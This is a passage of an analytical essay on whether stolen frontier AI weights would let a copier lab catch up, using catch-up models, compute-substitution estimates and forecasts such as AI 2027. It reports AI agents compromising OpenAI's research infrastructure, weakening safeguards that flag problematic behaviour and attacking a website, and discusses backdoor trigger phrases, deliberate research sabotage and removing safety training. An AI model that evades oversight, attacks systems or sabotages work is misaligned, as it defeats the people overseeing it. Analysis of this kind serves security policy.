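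## Would a stolen AI researcher supply the skills the copier lacks?

With Claude's weights, MiniMax could have kept the model working on its own research for as long as it liked.

### Why this theft could be different

In the earlier cases, people on the copier's side had to make sense of what they took. Moses Brown's spinning equipment didn't work until Slater arrived, and laboratories with detailed reports on the TEA laser still had to talk to someone who had built one. A stolen AI researcher could do much of this work itself. It could read the copier's code, work out why a training run keeps failing, and explain the fault to a junior engineer in terms the engineer knows. Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeepers do something similar for their colleagues, but a firm has only a few of them, while a copier could run as many instances of the model as its compute allowed.

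The model could also work on its own successor, which a stolen centrifuge could not do. If the successor were better at research, it could help build the one after that, and the gain from the theft would grow instead of fading.

In the bakery analogy, stealing an AI researcher would be like stealing the baker. A baker who can't explain how dough feels when it is ready can still make bread, so perhaps nobody would need to write the skill down. In the catch-up model, the theft would raise *r*, the copier's growth from its own research, and the originator couldn't undo that by improving its security.

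Some evidence already suggests that AI can give this kind of help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September study of the company's researchers, reports that staff find coding agents excellent at troubleshooting its research systems. A laboratory whose TEA laser wouldn't work needed much the same help.

### How much research do current models do?

A stolen model can replace the copier's missing absorptive capacity only if it can do research. The two most detailed sets of figures on whether models can do so come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

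| Company | What it measured | Earlier in 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| OpenAI | Success at monitoring training runs, unaided | – | 79% (August–October) |
| OpenAI | Success at writing code to run and serve models, unaided | – | 25% (August–October) |
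| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The OpenAI figures, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), cover tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. For its September study, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. It updated the method for the November figures. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so improved ability may not explain all of the rise since March.

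Anthropic's figure comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. It is a share of the company's research and development work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

In May, METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff and thought it gave little evidence about the risks of automated research, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. But a model that rates another model's work may miss mistakes it would have made too.

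METR later examined Anthropic with access to a lot of unpublished data. The main result, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

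Tests of public models support the same conclusion but don't measure the speed-up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing others' results is a large part of a copier's job, so a thief might value this ability even more than the originator does.

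### Would a copier get the same results?

All the figures in the table come from the companies that built the models. The agents worked with the originator's code and tools, and for people who had spent months learning which tasks to give them. A success rate of 46% therefore reflects the skill of OpenAI's staff as well as the model's. A copier's staff might choose tasks badly and get a lower rate. (They might also stick to easy tasks and get a higher one, which would tell them little.)

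Skilled staff also correct the agents when they go wrong. In OpenAI's September study, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Suppose a small project has five tasks, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one unaided. If the chances are independent, it will complete all five only 2% of the time. OpenAI can still finish the project because its staff will notice what went wrong and fix it. A copier without such staff would usually get stuck. If the agent's chance on each task rose to 90%, it would finish 59% of such projects on its own. The need for skilled staff could therefore shrink quickly as models improve.

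Models have also done less well on some work outside the companies that built them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the institute tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build frontier models, so the result is only a rough guide to how these models would do in a copier's laboratory.

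People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, but planning takes few words, so this may understate its share of the thinking.

A stolen model as capable as today's would probably help the copier most with understanding and applying what it already knows it wants. That would be a large gain for a lab with competent AI engineers, but much less useful, at least for now, to a state that had none.

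### What the weights leave out

A weights file contains the model's abilities but little of the process that produced them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post written in about an hour, Banerjee says that stolen weights would reveal the model's architecture "but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a thief could learn only a few techniques from the weights, and that the rest of the originator's know-how is scattered across developers' hard drives, internal documents, conversations and memories.

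| What the originator has | Is it in the weights? | How a copier might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Yes | No need |
| The architecture | Mostly | Work it out from the file |
| Training methods | A few traces | Experiment, or steal them separately |
| Training data | Fragments | Collect it, or have the model write some |
| Test environments, where models practise tasks and get scores | No | Have the model build new ones |
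| Tools that let the model act as an agent | No | Use public tools or build them |
| Researchers' judgement | Perhaps some | Hire people, or rely on the model's |

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a copier whose algorithms were a year out of date would need almost three times as much compute to train an equally good model.

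Knowing how to use AI in research also seems valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other AI developers. If a copier needed only the weights, Anthropic would have had less reason to redact this information, although some of it may have been ordinary trade secrets.

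Banerjee points out that anyone able to steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the company's algorithmic secrets too. But the thief couldn't take everything the staff know.

### Can a model pass on what nobody taught it to say?

The copier usually couldn't learn the makers' training methods by asking the stolen model, because an ordinary model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Claude could spend a year helping to train its successor, and Claude's own weights would contain no record of that work.

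Banerjee describes two exceptions. The originator might have trained the model on internal documents, or the model might use *online learning*, meaning its weights keep changing as it works. In either case, a thief might get the company's secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models were trained on such material, and thought that questioning might not bring it out even if they were.

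Originators have a reason to create the first exception themselves, because a model trained on records of the company's own research would probably be better at that research. But the main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of a secret. A model trained on everybody's notes would undo this by putting in one file what the company had divided among hundreds of people.

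The model may also have skills that it can't describe, such as choosing what to try next, which researchers learn mostly by doing research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Some research judgement therefore seems to be in the weights, and a copier could use it without anyone writing it down.

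That judgement might not suit the copier's laboratory, because the sessions were Anthropic's and what counts as a good next step there may depend partly on Anthropic's tools and earlier results. Slater had seen the machines he was rebuilding. A model that had never had access to the originator's training systems would lack that first-hand knowledge, however capable and well read it was. It would have to rediscover the missing details by experiment, as the Soviet bomb designers did, though probably much faster. It might also confidently pass on bad advice, like the laser builders who told others to machine their electrodes with precision even though banister rail would do.

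### Moving the model to other chips

The copier also needs software that runs the model's calculations in the right order, divides them among many chips and keeps those chips busy. Some of this software works with only one make of chip. If the originator ran its model on Google's TPUs, a copier with Nvidia chips would need different low-level code, and one with Chinese chips would need different code again. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with IBM's lowest-level code.

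Writing this code is similar to the work at which OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time. The stolen model also can't help until it is running. The copier could first write a slow, simple version of the code, or use another model to write the code. Once the stolen model was running on the slow version, it could help write a faster one.

Even an unreliable AI is well suited to making a model run faster on unfamiliar chips, because the copier can check the results. It can ask the fast and slow versions the same questions, compare their answers, and measure their speed. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, four attempts would succeed at least once 68% of the time. The true figure would be lower because attempts by the same model will often fail for the same reason. Even so, unfamiliar chips would probably only delay a copier that already runs large models, as several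 Chinese companies do.

A copier should also be able to replace a stolen model more easily than the Soviet bloc could replace IBM's architecture. People instruct AI models largely in ordinary language, so most of what a copier built around one model should work with another after some adjustment.

### Adapting the copy or building a successor

Once the model runs, the copier can improve it by training it further. This usually takes far less compute than training a new one from scratch, and the copier doesn't need to know how the originator did the earlier training. But the model keeps its size and architecture, along with any flaws the copier doesn't find. If the copier later steals a newer model, it will have to repeat its adaptations. A copier that only adapted stolen models would depend on the originator much as one that copied chips would.

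To train a successor from scratch, the copier needs data, test environments and a set of training methods that work together. The stolen model could help with all three by writing worked examples for the successor to learn from, building tests and fixing the training code. The successor wouldn't have to share the stolen model's architecture, so the copier could design it for whatever chips were available, a freedom the Soviet bloc gave up to stay compatible with IBM.

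Examples written by the stolen model would mostly help the successor get close to the stolen model, as in distillation. To surpass it, the successor must learn to do things the stolen model couldn't, by practising against good tests or by using better methods. Current models help with such work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but under researchers who have trained several generations of frontier models. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can take a less experienced lab through the whole process. If the stolen model can do so, the copy will compound; otherwise, the copier will have a very useful assistant that gradually goes out of date.

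### Would the copier's own research shrink or grow?

A government with a stolen AI researcher might be tempted to employ fewer human ones. East German planners felt a similar temptation, but it was weaker because stolen documents couldn't do an engineer's job. EconoTimes reports a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but a finance ministry might treat the answer as grounds for cutting research jobs.

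AI could also displace research by reducing how much people teach one another. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions where colleagues could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also fell. OpenAI presents this as progress, and the team that stopped now spends the time improving its systems. But people learn a lot by helping others find mistakes. OpenAI can do with less of this practice because it already has many experts, but a copier still trying to train its first ones may not be able to.

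The opposite argument is that AI makes each researcher more valuable. Suppose an AI did 26% of a lab's work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would go about 1.35 times as fast, and its pace would then depend on the people doing the other 74%, so a sensible lab would want more of them. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, yet the company was still hiring, at least for safety research. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record that month, though OpenAI had more compute by then too.

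At present, the second argument looks stronger for a lab that understands what its people contribute. The first may better describe what a government would do if it stole a model to save money. The first argument would also become stronger everywhere as AI took over more of the work. With complete automation, the copier's research could grow while its human researchers disappeared, and *r* would still be high in the catch-up model.

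Secrecy should do less damage than it did in East Germany. Even if the state let only a few people use the model, they could run thousands of instances that share findings with one another without the findings leaving the building.

### Can the copier trust the work?

A copier can easily check whether a program runs or a model scores higher on a test. It is much harder to check whether a new training method will still work in a run a hundred times larger, or whether the stolen AI has dropped a promising idea without saying so. Experienced researchers could often tell, but the copier that most needs a stolen AI researcher has the fewest of them, and it will have even fewer if it has let its own research shrink.

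Even the companies that build these models can't fully rely on them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. That month, agents also tried to attack Epoch AI's website during another company's test.

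OpenAI had trained its models, had systems for monitoring them, and could go back through its records to find out what had happened. A thief would have the model but not the monitoring systems or records. Banerjee notes that a thief could train away a model's safety restrictions so that it would help with anything. That wouldn't make its work more accurate or remove aims that nobody had noticed, and the extra training might introduce new faults.

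The originator might also have prepared for a theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, so that the developer could recognise a stolen copy. The same technique might make a model do slightly worse research in circumstances that only a thief would create. If the model occasionally recommended a poor experiment, the copier would find it very hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. The originator might not need to sabotage the model at all, since a copier that suspected sabotage would have to spend time checking for it.

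The copier could use a second model, perhaps one of its own, to check the stolen one. This should catch many ordinary errors, but a weaker model may miss the subtle ones, and a second instance of the stolen model may share its flaws. The safest method is to repeat the important experiments, as Khariton's team did with the American bomb. Those physicists could judge the results for themselves, and their government was willing to wait for them.

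## How far could a stolen AI researcher get with less compute than its originator?

Repeating experiments takes compute, and so does running the stolen AI to analyze the results. A thief can copy the model but has to run it on the chips they already have. For some Chinese labs, that is less than a tenth of what a leading American company has.

In the catch-up model, *r* is the copier's growth from its own research, and so far it has been a fixed number. When AI does the research, *r* depends on how capable the AI is, how much compute there is to run it, and how much is left for experiments.

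### Thinking and experiments

A stolen AI researcher lets the copier do much more thinking but not run more experiments, so the gain depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In a bakery with one oven, hiring more bakers helps only until the oven is full, because bakers and ovens are *complements*. But if a very good baker could tell from a recipe how the loaf would turn out, the bakery would need fewer trial loaves, and skill would be a *substitute* for oven time.

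Economists often describe this with a formula like the following:

research effort = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Thinking here is the AI's ability multiplied by the compute that runs it. ρ (rho) is positive if thinking and experiments are substitutes and negative if they are complements. If ρ is zero, research effort is the square root of their product. The table shows what happens if thinking increases and experiments stay the same.

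| ρ | Research effort with 100 times the thinking | Research effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 times | No limit |
| 0 | 10 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

If ρ is zero or higher, a copier with a stolen AI could keep raising its research effort without any new chips by improving the AI. If ρ is −1, even unlimited research ability would only double that effort, because progress would be limited by how fast the copier could run experiments.

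### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can substitute for compute, using what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, which is what we would expect if compute and thinking were substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means substitutes.

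But the largest models were growing too, so experiments at close to full size were becoming more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the same spending data supported the opposite conclusion. The companies were spending more and more on experiments whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that extra labor could not replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

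The study has only 27 yearly observations, and it assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. An error in that fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but it may well have changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't address the question, since it models only whether AI can replace human thinking and excludes bottlenecks in experiments.

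The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case that compute won't hold AI research back much. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that once AI automates AI research, better AI could produce still better AI at an accelerating pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) then addressed the objection that the compute needed for experiments would prevent this. Estimates of ρ from other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

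One reason is that the industrial estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. They also tend to come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, which is a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase. And as software improves, a lab needs less compute for its experiments, because it can train a test model of a given ability with less.

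A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are near the frontier, and that these don't come to need less compute. Forethought answers that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though such experiments became scarcer as training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips. This is good evidence against the extreme result, because if nothing could replace these experiments, hiring more researchers would not have helped. It is weaker evidence against milder bottlenecks, since the leading labs were also doubling or tripling their staff every year.

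In a paper it calls a rough note, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

### The same AI with a tenth of the compute

Suppose the copier has stolen the originator's AI and methods, and has staff who can use them, but has only a tenth of the compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the copier's research goes at 1/√10, or about 32%, of the originator's speed.

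If the originator's software becomes six times as good in a year, the copier's becomes 6^0.32, or about 1.8, times as good. The two were level after the theft, but a year later the copier is at 29% of the originator's level. ("Six times as good" means that the same result takes a sixth of the compute. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from about threefold to tenfold a year.)

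Whether the theft compounded depends on how fast the copier's software was improving before. If the copier's own research used to improve its software by a third each year, the theft has raised that rate to about 76%. Its advantage over where it would have been without the theft grows by about a third every year, so the theft has compounded. The copier still falls about eight months further behind the originator every year.

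A copier whose AI could replace experiments with thinking would still be at a disadvantage, because thinking uses compute too. The originator has ten times as much compute for both thinking and experiments, so in the formula above, its research effort is ten times as large whatever ρ is. Substitution affects how much the copier gains from having the AI at all, but the gap between the copier and the originator depends on how much faster research goes with ten times the effort, which the square root represents.

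The square root is an exponent of 0.5, but the true exponent could be quite different. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22, but losing chips doesn't reduce how much human researchers can think, as it does for an AI. Davidson and Houlden's own median assumptions imply an exponent of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on whether duplicated work wastes only thinking or also experiments.

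The next table shows the copier's share of the originator's level one year after the theft.

| Originator's compute, relative to the copier's | Exponent 0.22 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 78% | 59% | 47% |
| 10 times | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 100 times | 32% | 20% | 17% |

A copier that made no progress would end at 17% of the originator's level, so the stolen researcher is nearly useless in the bottom right corner. The gap stays closed only if extra compute makes no difference or the copier has as much compute as the originator. With an exponent of 0.5, a copier with twice the originator's compute would be about twice as advanced as the originator after a year.

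These figures leave out anything the copier goes on learning from the originator. Suppose it closes the gap at a rate *c* of 1 a year. Before the theft, the basic model's formula puts it at 40% of the frontier, or about six months behind, which is close to recent estimates for Chinese labs. The theft lifts it to 100%, but its long-run share rises only to 45%, and within a year it falls about nine-tenths of the way from 100% to 45%. A copier that was already good at following the originator would therefore get a brief jump and a fairly small lasting gain.

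They also assume research goes at a steady speed. But a better AI should do research faster, while the remaining ideas get harder to find. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, the first effect is slightly stronger, so each doubling of software quality takes about 3% less time than the last, at least until software nears its limits. Both sides would then speed up, with the originator ahead, and the copier's share would fall faster than in the table. At the pessimistic end of their range, each doubling takes about 37% longer than the last, so both sides would slow down and the copier's share would eventually settle at about 8%.

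For some purposes the share doesn't matter, as the Soviet bomb showed. If a dangerous capability needs software ten times better than what the copier stole, the originator reaches it in about 15 months, but the copier still gets there in about four years. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that thieves could use stolen AI to build more powerful systems without assembling a skilled research staff. They propose that developers have strong security before AI reaches the point where a handful of people with generic technical skills and little compute could get it to improve itself rapidly to catastrophic capabilities. They add that AI may never reach that point.

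### Methods that only pay off at scale

A copier needs compute as well as better software to train a better model. With a tenth of the originator's compute, its training runs will normally be a tenth of the size.

A copier could concentrate its compute on one big training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. A copier with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could have matched those runs, but only by giving up all its experiments.

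*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some reason to think that the final training run isn't the main obstacle. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent if labs need most of their compute to find good methods rather than to use them. In that case, a copier could have enough compute to train a good model but would struggle to discover how to train the next one.

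Some methods also work much better in large training runs. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models without the newer techniques and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale.

Most of the remaining efficiency gains seem to depend on how much compute is used for training. The main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. In small training runs, the Transformer was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage was several hundredfold. This switch and a better rule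 for balancing model size against training data together account for an estimated 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A copier with less compute would gain less from the same stolen method. Their figures imply that a lab with a tenth of the compute gets a bit less than half of the efficiency gain, so its real disadvantage would be about 22-fold instead of tenfold. It might also miss the next such method, because a technique that matters at full size may look mediocre in a small test. This is a long extrapolation, though, from models with at most 29 million parameters.

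Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A lab with little compute would look for methods that suit small runs, as DeepSeek has. A copier that did this would be doing its own research in a direction the originator had neglected, which is a better sign of compounding than repeating the originator's work.

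### What would the AI labour cost?

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A copier that gave 1,000 researchers the same amount for 250 working days would use $600 million of AI a year. It would pay for chips and electricity but not the originator's profit, so its bill would be lower, and many governments could afford it.

Replacing the researchers would cost far more. In August, OpenAI's agents did about three workdays of work for each human workday, so a workday of AI labour costs very roughly $800. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which together would do 900 workdays of thinking a day. For a lab of 1,000 people, that would cost about $180 billion a year at $800 a workday. The price of AI labour would have to fall a very long way before a copier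 could afford such a workforce, and the originator could afford one sooner.

Paying for that much AI work might also be a waste. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on a run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 per 1% speedup. If research in general is like this, the originator gains little from running ten times as many agents, and the gap would reopen more slowly than in the worked case. The copier would also gain less from the theft. But this was one small task, and the agents' curve came from a single run.

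### Two forecasts of what a theft would do

AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, includes such a theft, and Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) explains the assumptions behind it. In the scenario, China is about six months behind the leading American company until early 2027, when it steals the weights of that company's best model, Agent-2. It then stays two or three months behind for the rest of the year because it has less compute.

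That is better for the copier than the worked case. To fall only three months behind in a year of steady progress, a copier has to do research at 75% of the originator's speed. This takes more than half the originator's compute if the exponent is 0.5, but only slightly more than a quarter if it is 0.22. China could also stay that close with less compute if it kept learning from American work or stole again.

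Repeated thefts would keep the copier much closer to the originator. In the worked case, a copier that stole the latest model every six months would never fall below 54% of the originator's level, and one that stole every three months would never fall below 74%. If thefts succeeded at random, once a year on average, the copier would be above 43% of the originator's level half of the time. If better security reduced successful thefts to one every three years on average, that level would drop to 8%. A copier that stayed close by stealing would still depend on theft, even if its own research had also improved.

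AI 2027 describes only one theft of weights. It treats a second as plausible but assumes that tighter security and the small remaining gap would make it less worthwhile. Dean estimates that American companies would need about a year of top-priority government help to go from resisting criminal groups to resisting the most capable states. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect, because the most important ones from any month might fit into 10 kilobytes of text, and about a thousand employees could probably reproduce them from memory. A copier that could no longer steal weights might therefore still get the originator's new methods.

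In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep those secrets.

The arithmetic works only if the lead is that long. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, before counting some further gains. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years and a hundredfold advantage about four. At the sixfold rate of the worked case, they take about 15 and 31 months. Chinese labs now seem to be months behind, and at the sixfold rate, six months of secrets are equivalent to about 2.4 times as much compute. It is hard to tell whether these labs have stayed this close through leaks, distillation or their own work, so the prediction about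 well-kept secrets hasn't really been tested.

Once both sides have the secrets, compute decides who moves faster. So the thief could still stay behind, as in AI 2027, even if Aschenbrenner is right that secrets are the most valuable thing to steal.

Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before progress took off. In that case, he wrote, "Any lead the US had would vanish." In the worked case, the lead would vanish on the day of the theft and then grow back by eight months a year. But he also argued that China might be able to build more computing capacity than the United States, in which case the lead would not grow back. He also worried about lost time, since a company with a lead of a month or two can't be as careful as one with a lead of a year or two.

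### Is automation already speeding up progress?

If AI has already made the originators' research much faster, a thief could hope for a similar speed-up. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found limited evidence on whether the current, partial automation of research is accelerating AI capabilities in general. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

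Anthropic's figures don't give a reliable estimate of how much progress sped up, because the result depends heavily on which model starts the new trend. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of those figures, progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6.

An earlier acceleration in AI capabilities began in 2024, when AI was doing very little of the labs' research, so automation probably didn't cause it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

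In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The timing fits automation, since OpenAI's agents became much more useful in the same months, but it would also fit a single big discovery or better training data. The figures cover only OpenAI's models, tested on its own code.

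Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, and models had gained about 16 points since the company launched its coding agent. That is about 9% a point, which falls short of 15% even though the staff's estimate is probably too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably raised productivity more than the first ones.

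OpenAI's pretraining has clearly sped up, but nobody has worked out how much of the speedup came from AI. A thief would need to know this, because stealing the weights would transfer the speed that came from the model's ability but not the speed that came from new chips, better data or experienced staff.

### What if the originator pauses?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. If the originator slows down and the thief doesn't, the result of the worked case can be very different.

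Suppose the originator stops improving its AI one year after the theft, when the copier is at 29% of its level. The copier then needs another 2.2 years to catch up, though this estimate depends on the same uncertain numbers as before. With an exponent of 0.22, the copier is less far behind and improves faster, so it needs only eight months. If the exponent is 0.5 and the originator started with only twice the copier's compute, the copier needs five months.

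In the main case, the copier catches up whenever the originator works at less than 32% of its normal speed. Some proposals would slow the originator but keep it above that speed. Pachocki suggests that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each lab stay below a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a lab could keep improving its models that way. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If the originator slowed to about half speed from the day of the theft, the copier would be at about 69% after a year instead of 29%. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to closed models under such a limit.

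The more the theft has compounded, the more dangerous it is for the originator to pause. A dependent copier that does no research of its own keeps getting closer to the stationary frontier but never passes it, because there is nothing new to copy. A copier that has the stolen researcher and a *c* of 1, and that had settled at 45%, would draw level after about ten months and then take the lead.

The originator keeps its chips during a pause, so it can return to its old speed afterwards. IFP proposes that companies use the time and compute to make automated research safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time. In the model, a larger compute advantage does mean that the originator loses less of its lead during a pause of any given length.

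The originator would benefit from waiting to finish its AI researcher until it could protect the weights, because a thief would have nothing comparable to steal in the meantime. Dean's estimate suggests the wait might be about a year, but rivals would use that year to build their own AI researchers. Aschenbrenner foresaw this choice between delaying and risking theft, and wanted companies to start on security years in advance so that they wouldn't have to make it.
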